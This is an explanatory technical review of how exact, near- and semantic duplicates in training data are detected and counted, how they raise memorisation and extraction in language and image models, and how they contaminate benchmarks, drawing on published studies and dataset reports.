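# How duplicated and near-duplicated training data affect what neural networks memorise and do

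## What counts as a duplicate, and how memorisation is measured

C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages for training language models, contains one 61-word sentence 61,036 times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) reported this finding in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. The sentence is garbled advertising copy for wedding decorations and begins "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements". C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs, but the sentence remained, presumably because the text around it changed from page to page.

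Large training sets of both text and images contain a great deal of repetition, which affects what a neural network retains. Here, a model has memorised a training example (a document, a passage, or an image with its caption) if it retains more of that example than it could predict from the rest of its data. It may then output the example, which is a privacy problem if the example is someone's phone number and a copyright problem if it is a chapter of a novel. How strongly repetition increases memorisation depends on how researchers define a repeat and how they detect retention, and they have done both in several ways.

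### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. The training error, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A correct token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given probability 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01. Training on each further copy of a passage adjusts the parameters to make the same tokens more probable again.

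Most current image generators are diffusion models. The training procedure mixes random noise into an image and gives the network the noisy version with its caption. The network estimates the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the added noise. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. If the same image appears repeatedly with the same caption, the network is trained to recover the same image each time.

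### Four kinds of duplicate

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The ferry to Morvane leaves the north pier at six each morning and returns before dark." Other pages might contain any of the following.

| Kind | Version on the other page | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The ferry to Morvane leaves the north pier at six each morning and returns before dark. | None |
| Near-duplicate | The ferry to Morvane leaves the north pier at seven each morning and returns before dark. | A small part of the wording, here the hour |
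| Fuzzy duplicate | The ferry to Morvane leaves the stone pier at six every morning and returns long before dark. | Two tokens replaced, one inserted |
| Semantic duplicate | Boats for Morvane sail daily at 6 a.m. from the northern jetty and are back by nightfall. | Nearly all the wording, but hardly the meaning |

"Near-duplicate" is the broad term, which also covers images, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels. A fuzzy duplicate is a near-duplicate of a text passage in which some tokens have been replaced, inserted or reordered. The term is most useful in experiments that control the number of changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, for example, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) replaced between 1 and 32 tokens in each 100-token sequence with words that a second language model proposed. Usage varies, however, and *FOLD* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning training data, applies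 "fuzzy deduplication" to near-duplicates in general.

Real near-duplicates often come from templates. One pair that Lee and colleagues print from C4 consists of two flight advertisements, for Halifax to Basel and Maui to Dubrovnik, that use the same sentences with different places, months and numbers. Another pair, from a news dataset, differs by a comma and some spacing. Two texts can also be close in wording but not in meaning, or the reverse. In the ferry example, the near-duplicate changes the departure time, while the paraphrase keeps it but shares few words with the original.

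One document can have several kinds of duplicate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, traces an Estonian medical text, which the model partly reproduced, to its sources in the training data. The text appeared three times in the Estonian portion and twice in the parallel (translated) portion, and the portions for other languages contained translations of it.

### Copies, epochs and shared passages

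The repeat count of an example is the number of times it appears in training. It rises when the dataset contains several copies of the example or when training makes several full passes over the dataset, called epochs. Ten copies in one epoch and one copy in ten epochs both give a repeat count of ten, but the two cases differ. Extra epochs multiply every example's count by the same factor, while copies raise the count of only some examples. The wedding sentence, for instance, carries 61,036 times the weight of a sentence that occurs once. Copies also tend to appear in different contexts, whereas each epoch repeats the whole document unchanged.

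Duplication can involve whole documents or only passages that otherwise different documents share. Lee and colleagues searched for the two separately, looking for pairs of documents that overlap heavily as wholes and for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur verbatim in more than one document. Either search alone misses some duplicates. The flight advertisements, for example, are nearly the same document, but differing names and dates interrupt the shared text so often that no run of 50 tokens is identical.

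For the same reason, a count of exact copies is only a lower bound on exposure. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up passages from well-known novels in an index that counts exact matches in two public training sets. The index misses copies in which a curly quotation mark or a moved line break changes the token sequence. Sentences of 10 to 16 words mostly kept their counts, but a paragraph of 140 words typically returned zero, although the datasets held many copies of the book.

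### Measures of memorisation

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, group published definitions of memorisation into exact, approximate, prompt-based and influence-based. In practice, most of the evidence comes from five measurements.

The simplest way to measure memorisation is to let a model generate text without a prompt and search the training data for the output. Lee and colleagues did this and reported the share of output tokens that belonged to copied passages. This method requires no guess about what the model might have memorised, but it mainly finds passages the model produces often. A passage that appears once in a million samples will almost certainly not appear in a thousand, and one that the model produces only after a particular lead-in may never appear.

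*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition of extraction from a prefix: a string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs it when prompted with some *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

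A model can fail a prefix test on text it has retained. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi. Given "pi is 3.14159", it produced the first 799 digits.

A successful test can also mislead, because some continuations are easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries that postdate the data. With a continuation of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive level of 1.84% set from the later passages. Predictability could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. Longer matches are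 rarer but much better evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to contain older text.

Greedy decoding also gives only a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate how probable the whole continuation is when the system picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. For a continuation *y* of 50 tokens this is a product:

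P(*y* | prefix) = P(*y*₁ | prefix) × P(*y*₂ | prefix, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*₅₀ | prefix, *y*₁ … *y*₄₉)

The product of the token probabilities falls quickly. Fifty tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.61, and fifty at 0.9 give about 0.005. If a passage has probability *P*, the chance of generating it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. In one case, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token second at just one position, 37 tokens into the continuation. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the text. Under random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the full passage had a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average to generate it, and 17 for a 95% chance.

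This measure doesn't specify how high the probability has to be. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum probability above which an extraction counts as successful. Cooper and colleagues point out that there are two separate thresholds. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may still be much more probable than any comparable text from outside the model's training data, which would be evidence of memorisation, but producing it with 95% certainty would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. They call a text extractably memorised only if it passes this comparison and also appears within a realistic number of attempts. The basic calculation also covers only one prefix and one exact wording, although Hayes and colleagues define a version that accepts close matches.

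Membership inference uses a score computed from the model's probabilities to judge whether a known text was in the training data. The model does not have to output the text. Low loss suggests membership. Shilov and colleagues divide the model's loss by that of a second, reference model, so that sentences that are easy to predict are not mistaken for training data. Results are usually summarised by the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In Shilov and colleagues' setting, the AUC was 0.59 for sequences inserted into the training data once and 0.90 for those inserted ten times.

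An AUC depends heavily on the choice of non-members. Nik Khah built most of his by changing one word in a real sentence, such as "house" to "cottage". The AUC was 0.60 for ordinary sentences from the middle of novels and 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. When he replaced the altered famous lines with newly composed prose, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, with the same model and the same members. These values are imprecise because there were only twelve famous lines. The one-word edits also introduced a bias. The model assigned the original a higher probability in over 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether the original had one copy or a hundred, which suggests that the difference came from the author's better choice of word.

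Counterfactual memorisation comes closest to the definition at the start of this section. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the average accuracy on an example among models trained with it, minus the average among models trained without it. For each of three datasets they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. A press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, while two templated articles on stock options, which differed in the company and the prices, scored about 0.036.

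Those low scores follow from the definition. A model trained without one of the articles could still learn from the similar ones, so leaving it out made little difference. If the same design were applied to the whole of C4, a model trained without one particular copy of the wedding sentence would still see some 15,000 others. The score would be close to zero however readily the model recited the sentence. The same repeated text can therefore score high on extraction and low on counterfactual memorisation, because extraction tests whether a model reproduces the wording, while counterfactual memorisation measures the effect of a single copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* rejects the counterfactual method as impractical for large models because it takes hundreds or thousands of training runs.

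### Whether a near-copy was "in" the training data

All these measures except unprompted generation start from a text that is assumed either to have been in the training data or not. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who suspects that a developer used his article and gains access to ten trillion tokens of training data. If he searches for his own words, he will not find a paraphrase, a translation or a version with the wrong capitalisation.

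In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token document openings that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers searched the data for text similar to a random few of these, and in every case found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When they also removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, models trained on the remaining data still completed about 1%, and a growing share of these were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They therefore distinguish completion, where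 the model outputs the text, from extraction, where the model outputs the text and there is proof that it was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues instead call near-duplicates of training sequences "functionally members", because training included their content, even if with small variations. Their definition uses a measure of distance between sequences, such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance ε. A sequence is a member if the training data contain any sequence of the same length within distance ε of it, so setting ε to zero gives exact membership. If the tolerance is one edit and a dataset contains only the seven o'clock ferry sentence, the six o'clock sentence is also a member. On this view, most of the 40% were members all along, and their completion is evidence of memorisation, not an argument against using completions as evidence.

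The two groups mostly agree about what happened, since both attribute the surviving completions largely to near-copies. Allowing for small edits is the more useful convention for natural text, but it does not settle every case. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many scrambled versions of an unseen text, with random tokens substituted or the case of letters flipped, and the models then completed the original. Flipping the case can change almost every token, so the original would count as a non-member under a small edit-distance limit. Cooper and colleagues themselves note that it is hard to design a similarity measure that captures memorisation without mixing in generalisation.

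The wider definition also makes true non-members harder to find, because a control text must not closely resemble anything in the training data either. One of their controls, the novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, was published after the tested model's training cutoff. But it repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove those passages before using the book as a baseline.

Membership inference can wrongly identify an article as training data when only near-copies of it were present. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on news data in which they could include or omit an article and, separately, its syndicated near-copies. They set a test to produce 1% false positives when neither was present. When the data contained the near-copies but not the article itself, the test labelled 99.70% of the absent articles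 as members. For articles without near-copies, the error stayed between 1% and 2%. The test scores separated models trained on the near-copies from models trained on neither with an AUC of 0.98, but once the near-copies were present, they detected the addition of the exact article with an AUC of only 0.75. A positive result therefore supports the claim that the training data held either the article or a near-copy, and determining which requires the dataset itself or the developer's records.

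## How duplicates are found and how common they are

The 360 million documents in C4 form about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs, which is far too many to compare. Practical methods instead sort or group the data so that likely duplicates end up together. The method that needs the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, so a single pass over the data finds every exact duplicate. Changing a comma changes the number, so finding partial copies and near-duplicates requires other methods.

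### Suffix arrays for shared passages

To find passages that otherwise different documents share, Lee and colleagues use a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The word "banana" has six, which in alphabetical order are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The suffix array of "banana" lists the starting positions of its suffixes in alphabetical order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. If a string occurs twice in a text, two suffixes begin with it, and alphabetical order puts them next to each other. Here the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2.

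The program joins all the documents in a training set into one long sequence, builds the suffix array and compares each suffix only with the next one in the array. If two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, the shared text is a repeated passage. Indexing C4 took under 12 hours on a machine with 96 cores, and removing the duplicates took less than another hour.

Strings of fewer than 10 tokens recur constantly because ordinary language is full of stock phrases. Lee and colleagues inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand and found no accidental ones, then set the minimum length at 50 tokens to be safe. Their counts therefore leave out many shorter passages that are probably copies too.

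Building a single suffix array for trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually split the data into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* that this method never compares copies in different shards. If a passage has *C* copies spread at random over *N* shards, the chance that a given copy is alone in its shard is (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C*−1). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a search over 57 shards. With random assignment, a given copy would be alone in its shard 98% of the time if the passage occurs twice, and 17% of the time if it occurs 100 times. Searching by shard therefore works well on boilerplate but misses most passages with only a few copies.

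### MinHash for near-duplicate documents

MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them directly. Lee and colleagues apply it as follows.

1. Cut each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity *s* of two documents, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
2. Apply a hash function to every run and keep only the smallest resulting number. Each run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minima agree only if a shared run has it. They therefore agree with probability *s*.
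3. Repeat this with 9,000 different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers.
4. Divide the signature into *r* = 450 groups of *b* = 20 numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group.
5. For candidate pairs only, calculate the true Jaccard index and the edit similarity, which is 1 minus the number of token edits divided by the length of the longer document. Pairs that score above 0.8 on both are duplicates.
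6. Link the duplicates into clusters and keep one document from each.

All *b* numbers in one group agree with probability *s*^*b*. The chance that no group agrees is (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*, so a pair becomes a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*

For a similarity of 0.8, *s*^*b* is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. The chance that all 450 groups fail is 0.9885⁴⁵⁰, about 0.005, so the method catches more than 99% of such pairs. It catches about 30% of pairs at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6.

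Many developers use far shorter signatures to save computation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on multilingual web data, uses 14 groups of 8 numbers, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 groups of 8. The formula gives these chances of becoming a candidate pair:

| Similarity | 450 groups of 20 | 14 groups of 8 | 8 groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 21% | 13% |
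| 0.7 | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% |

Shorter signatures separate similar from dissimilar pairs less sharply. With 8 groups of 8 hash values, nearly a quarter of the pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8 are missed. A later check can discard the extra candidates, but it cannot recover the missed pairs.

The size of the runs matters as much as the number of groups. The six o'clock and seven o'clock ferry sentences each contain 12 five-word runs. Changing the hour alters five of them, so the sentences share 7 of 17 distinct runs and have a similarity of only 0.41, although just one of their 16 words differs. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* instead uses runs of five characters, which gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.85. They would then count as duplicates at its threshold of 0.8. One changed word has less effect in longer texts.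 In a 500-word page, it leaves a similarity of 0.98 even with five-word runs.

Current systems often chain several methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that starts with exact hashing, then finds candidate duplicates with a fast MinHash search and checks their edit distance. The developers accept some false positives so that the process is fast enough to rerun whenever new data arrive.

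### Embeddings for meaning and images

A paraphrase may share no five-word run with the original, and two copies of a photograph may have no pixel values in common after one is resized. Developers compare such items using a neural network that turns each text or image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The network is trained to give similar items embeddings that point in similar directions. Developers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. A search index finds each item's nearest neighbours, and pairs with a similarity above a chosen threshold count as duplicates.

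For images, a simpler method called perceptual hashing often comes first. To build a training set of 103.8 million image-caption pairs, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026, *MONET*) converted each image to a 32-by-32 greyscale version, kept the 64 values that describe its broadest patterns of light and dark, and recorded whether each value was above or below the median. The resulting 64-bit code survives resizing and compression but not flipping or cropping. It also matches unrelated pictures with the same layout, such as a bee and a coffee mug, each on a plain background.

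They therefore followed it with SSCD, an embedding network trained to recognise altered copies of an image, and merged pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. On inspection, pairs above this threshold were consistently altered copies, such as crops, flips and recoloured versions, while pairs below it were different pictures of related subjects. Charts were an exception. Two bar charts made from the same template scored 0.92, although their titles and data were unrelated.

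### How much text is duplicated

Lee and colleagues ran both of their text methods on four English datasets: C4, the news collection RealNews, LM1B (single sentences from news commentary) and the English part of the Wikipedia dataset Wiki-40B. The last column of the table covers the validation set, the data that developers hold back to test a model on unseen text.

| Dataset | Near-duplicates, % of training examples | Repeated 50-token passages, % of training tokens | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training |
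|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

Most clusters in C4 were small, and 1.8 million were pairs. But 280 clusters had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933. Much of this text came from templates, like the flight advertisements. In the news datasets, many near-duplicates were the same article on several sites. One pair in LM1B differs only at the start, where one version has "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". RealNews's builders had removed articles whose first 100 characters matched, but that test misses duplicates with even a small change like this at the start.

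The two methods can also give different results for which dataset is more repetitive. LM1B has a higher share of near-duplicates than C4 but far fewer repeated passages, because 90% of its sentences are shorter than the 50 tokens needed for a match.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used exact hashing to count identical documents in ten datasets. By this measure, C4 appears to have no duplicates. In The Pile, another collection for training language models, more than 60% of documents have an identical copy, mainly because its builders deliberately included some sources several times. The figure for RedPajama is about 50%.

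Raw web data is even more repetitive because crawlers revisit the same sites. The Olmo 3 team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had 38.7 billion documents left after filtering for language and quality. Exact hashing removed 67% of these, leaving 12.8 billion. MinHash then removed 23% of the remainder, and a search for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes removed 14% of the remaining text. MinHash removed only 2.3% of a separate collection of academic PDFs.

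Deduplication can miss duplicates in older printed texts. It removed 0.225% of the text in the Polish corpus, partly because its method cannot match a clean transcription of a book to a scan of another edition full of recognition errors. The two share few exact runs of words. MinHash on whole documents also misses a short text inside a longer one. In a later check of 2,944 documents sampled for the held-out set, about 6% were at least half contained in the training data.

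### What survives deduplication

Removing near-duplicate documents leaves many repeated passages in the documents that remain. Wang and colleagues split a corpus into lines after MinHash deduplication and counted how often each line occurred in the corpus, treating lines that differed only in their numbers as the same. Lines that occurred once made up 54.2% of the text, those that occurred two to four times made up 21.8%, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%. The most frequent lines were mostly menus, licences and advertisements. The less frequent ones included quotations, ordinary paragraphs and text from different versions of a page, which a developer may well want to keep.

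Inexact copies are more numerous than exact ones, at least around heavily repeated text. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens made from RedPajama by removing documents with a similarity above 0.8, which cut the data by nearly half. They picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each still occurred about 1,000 times word for word, then searched 5% of the dataset for fuzzy duplicates of them and extrapolated to the rest.

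On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies also had 3,000 fuzzy copies within an edit distance of 10 tokens and over 20,000 within 50. Some of these came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a single template with different names and details. The averages do not describe typical text, because the researchers chose sequences that were heavily repeated. But more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times.

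A search for shared 50-token passages would remove only some of these copies, because two well-placed edits can break a 100-token sequence into runs of fewer than 50. Shilov and colleagues estimate that after such a search each sequence would still have about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within a distance of 20 and 6,000 within 30, which are close enough to add to memorisation.

Duplicates in meaning are harder to count. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured the gap (1 minus cosine similarity) between each document and its nearest neighbour. This gap shrinks as a sample grows, even without duplicates, because more documents share the same space. For *N* points spread evenly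 in *d* dimensions, the average gap should shrink as a power law, in proportion to *N*^(−2/*d*).

The smaller samples followed a power law of this kind. In samples of more than 10 million documents, the gap shrank much faster than the law predicted, so a small sample of a corpus underestimates how many close neighbours the whole contains. In Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, the gap began to shrink faster than predicted at about a tenth of that sample size, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied. Close neighbours are not always duplicates, however, since two independent explanations of photosynthesis would also have similar embeddings.

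### Overlap between training and test data

A validation example with a near-duplicate in the training data can measure recall instead of performance on unseen text. In the table above, one in seven RealNews validation examples has such a near-duplicate. The wedding sentence from C4 also occurs 61 times in C4's validation set.

The same problem affects benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. *What's In My Big Data?* checked 82 benchmark test sets against four training datasets, counting an item as present if all its input text occurred in a single document. For 15 of the test sets, at least 5% of the items were present in one of the datasets. One dataset, RedPajama, contained more than half of the items in eight of the test sets.

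Searching by meaning gives much higher figures. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings for 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages. They retrieved the closest matches for each test problem and had a language model judge whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test problem. By this standard, 75.9% of the CodeForces programming-contest problems had a semantic duplicate, as did every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. At least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the training data verbatim, an error the Olmo team has since corrected.

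The definition of a semantic duplicate is broad. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of code will include one. The result also depends on how many of the closest matches the judge checks. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a semantic duplicate as their single closest match, and the 75.9% comes from checking the top 100. Cosine similarity alone would not have identified duplicates reliably, since the judge accepted only 60% to 85% of pairs even above 0.8.

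Standard filters find few semantic duplicates because they look for shared wording. Beam's developers, for example, remove a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the semantic duplicates they found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

Image datasets also overlap with the test sets used to evaluate models. In *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing training data for image-text models, about 2.8% of the downloaded images were near-duplicates of evaluation images, using a cosine similarity above 0.604 as the threshold.

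### How many images are duplicated

The best-known estimate is for LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, estimated that roughly 700 million of the images, about a third, are duplicates. They used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and compressed them heavily so that a machine with 32 GB of memory could process the whole set in several days.

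Compression makes distances approximate, so even an image and its own compressed version are some distance apart. Webster and colleagues therefore used a relative threshold. They counted image A as a duplicate of image B if the distance between A and B was within 1% of the distance between B and its own compressed version. About 91% of the pairs they checked were also duplicates according to the uncompressed embeddings. They expected the method to miss some duplicates.

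Other definitions of a duplicate give different rates for closely related data. When only the captions are compared, using exact hashing, 1.25 billion LAION-2B entries share their text with another entry, including a million captioned "Front Cover". Many of these entries must have different images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites a finding that about half of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller set, are so close in meaning to others that removing them does not harm a CLIP model.

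The deduplication rates reported for two 2026 image datasets are not comparable, although both teams used SSCD. Deduplication removed 8.0% of MONET, while *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, reports removing about 20% of its images. A lower similarity threshold removes more images from the same collection, and *HiDream-O1-Image* does not state its threshold. Its team also sorted the images into 16,000 groups and searched only within each group, so the search would have missed near-duplicates in different groups.

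The MONET figure also depends on where the count starts. The 8.0% includes images that safety filters removed; deduplication alone removed about 6% at that stage. Aubin and colleagues had already deleted 19.7 million duplicates from the individual sources before merging them. With those included, deduplication removed about 19% of the images, which is close to HiDream's figure. Without HiDream's threshold, however, we cannot tell whether the two collections were equally repetitive.

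## What trained language models reveal about repeated text

A few language models are public along with their training data, so anyone can count how often a passage occurs in the data and test whether the model reproduces it. This costs far less than training models for an experiment, and it covers real text at full scale. However, passages are not repeated at random, so those with many copies may differ from the rest in other ways.

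### Extraction by repeat count, model size and prompt length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, from 2022, is still the best-known study of this kind. It mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on The Pile. A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages, so the researchers sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 passages from each band at each of several lengths up to 500 tokens. They gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as extractable if greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly.

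The extractable share grew log-linearly with model size, repeat count and prompt length, so each time one of these grew by a fixed factor, the share rose by a roughly fixed number of percentage points. A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the model with 2.7 billion parameters, given 150 tokens of context, reproduced 53.6% of those with 100 copies. For the largest model, the share rose from 33% with a 50-token prompt to 65% with 450 tokens.

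These percentages come from a sample in which repeated text is heavily over-represented. The researchers used a separate random sample to estimate that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of The Pile that GPT-2 XL, a model trained on other web text, could not.

GPT-2 served as a check on whether larger models were simply better at guessing. It completed about 6% of the main sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. The text GPT-2 completed was mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. General skill at prediction therefore explains only a small part of the GPT-Neo result.

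### How often repeated text appears without a prompt

Prompting a model with text from its training data shows what it can reproduce under favourable conditions. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models produce training text without such a prompt. They generated large amounts of text from models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in the generated text. They then scaled the counts to estimate how often each sequence would appear in an output as large as the training set.

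On average, the models generated a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Yet they generated both less often than a program that picked passages at random from that data.

These two results are compatible because the first compares two kinds of text and the second compares the model with its training data. Suppose that, in an output as large as the training set, a single-copy sequence appears 0.001 times on average and a ten-copy sequence appears once, a ratio of 1,000. A program that sampled the training data would produce the first sequence once and the second ten times on average, a ratio of only 10. The model produces the single-copy sequence at a thousandth of the program's rate and the ten-copy sequence at a tenth, so repetition brings the model closer to the rate expected from copying its data.

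The same steep growth occurred with longer and shorter sequences, in larger and smaller models, and with different ways of sampling tokens. Kandpal and colleagues had expected text with twice as many copies to appear about twice as often, and they did not explain why the growth was steeper.

Repetition also made it easier to recognise training text among a model's outputs. Kandpal and colleagues applied three membership tests to generated sequences. The AUC was close to 0.5 (chance level) for sequences that appeared once in the training data and reached 0.90 for heavily repeated ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best test identified up to 60% of heavily repeated sequences but only 10% of those that appeared once.

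### Whole books and songs

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These estimates are averages over random passages, which make memorisation look rare. The rate for an individual work can be far higher or lower.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and became training data for several models. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that each model, given the first half of the window, would produce the second half exactly. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

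By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of random Books3 passages, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model regenerated nearly the whole Harry Potter book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But for most of the 200 books, the memorised share was under 2%. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, at a stricter minimum probability of 1%. All three models had both books in their training data.

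| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* extracted | Share of *Sandman Slim* extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Copies outside Books3 are an obvious explanation for the difference between the two books. The researchers suspected this in advance and deliberately included popular titles, but they did not count copies. Their best evidence comes from Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were extractable from it, all of them widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous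 quotations that the researchers found in many places online.

Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 are similar in size and were both trained on Books3, but the table shows that Llama 3.1 reproduced more than three times as much of *Harry Potter*. Meta may have trained Llama 3.1 on more copies from other sources or made more passes over the same copies, but the study could not separate the effects of either from those of other changes in training.

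More recent work confirms that much of this text is memorised, not merely predictable. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on four books, comparing each with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than anything original in the newer book. By this test, the model had memorised just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, about half of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. However, even with 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be 95% certain to come out word for word at least once.

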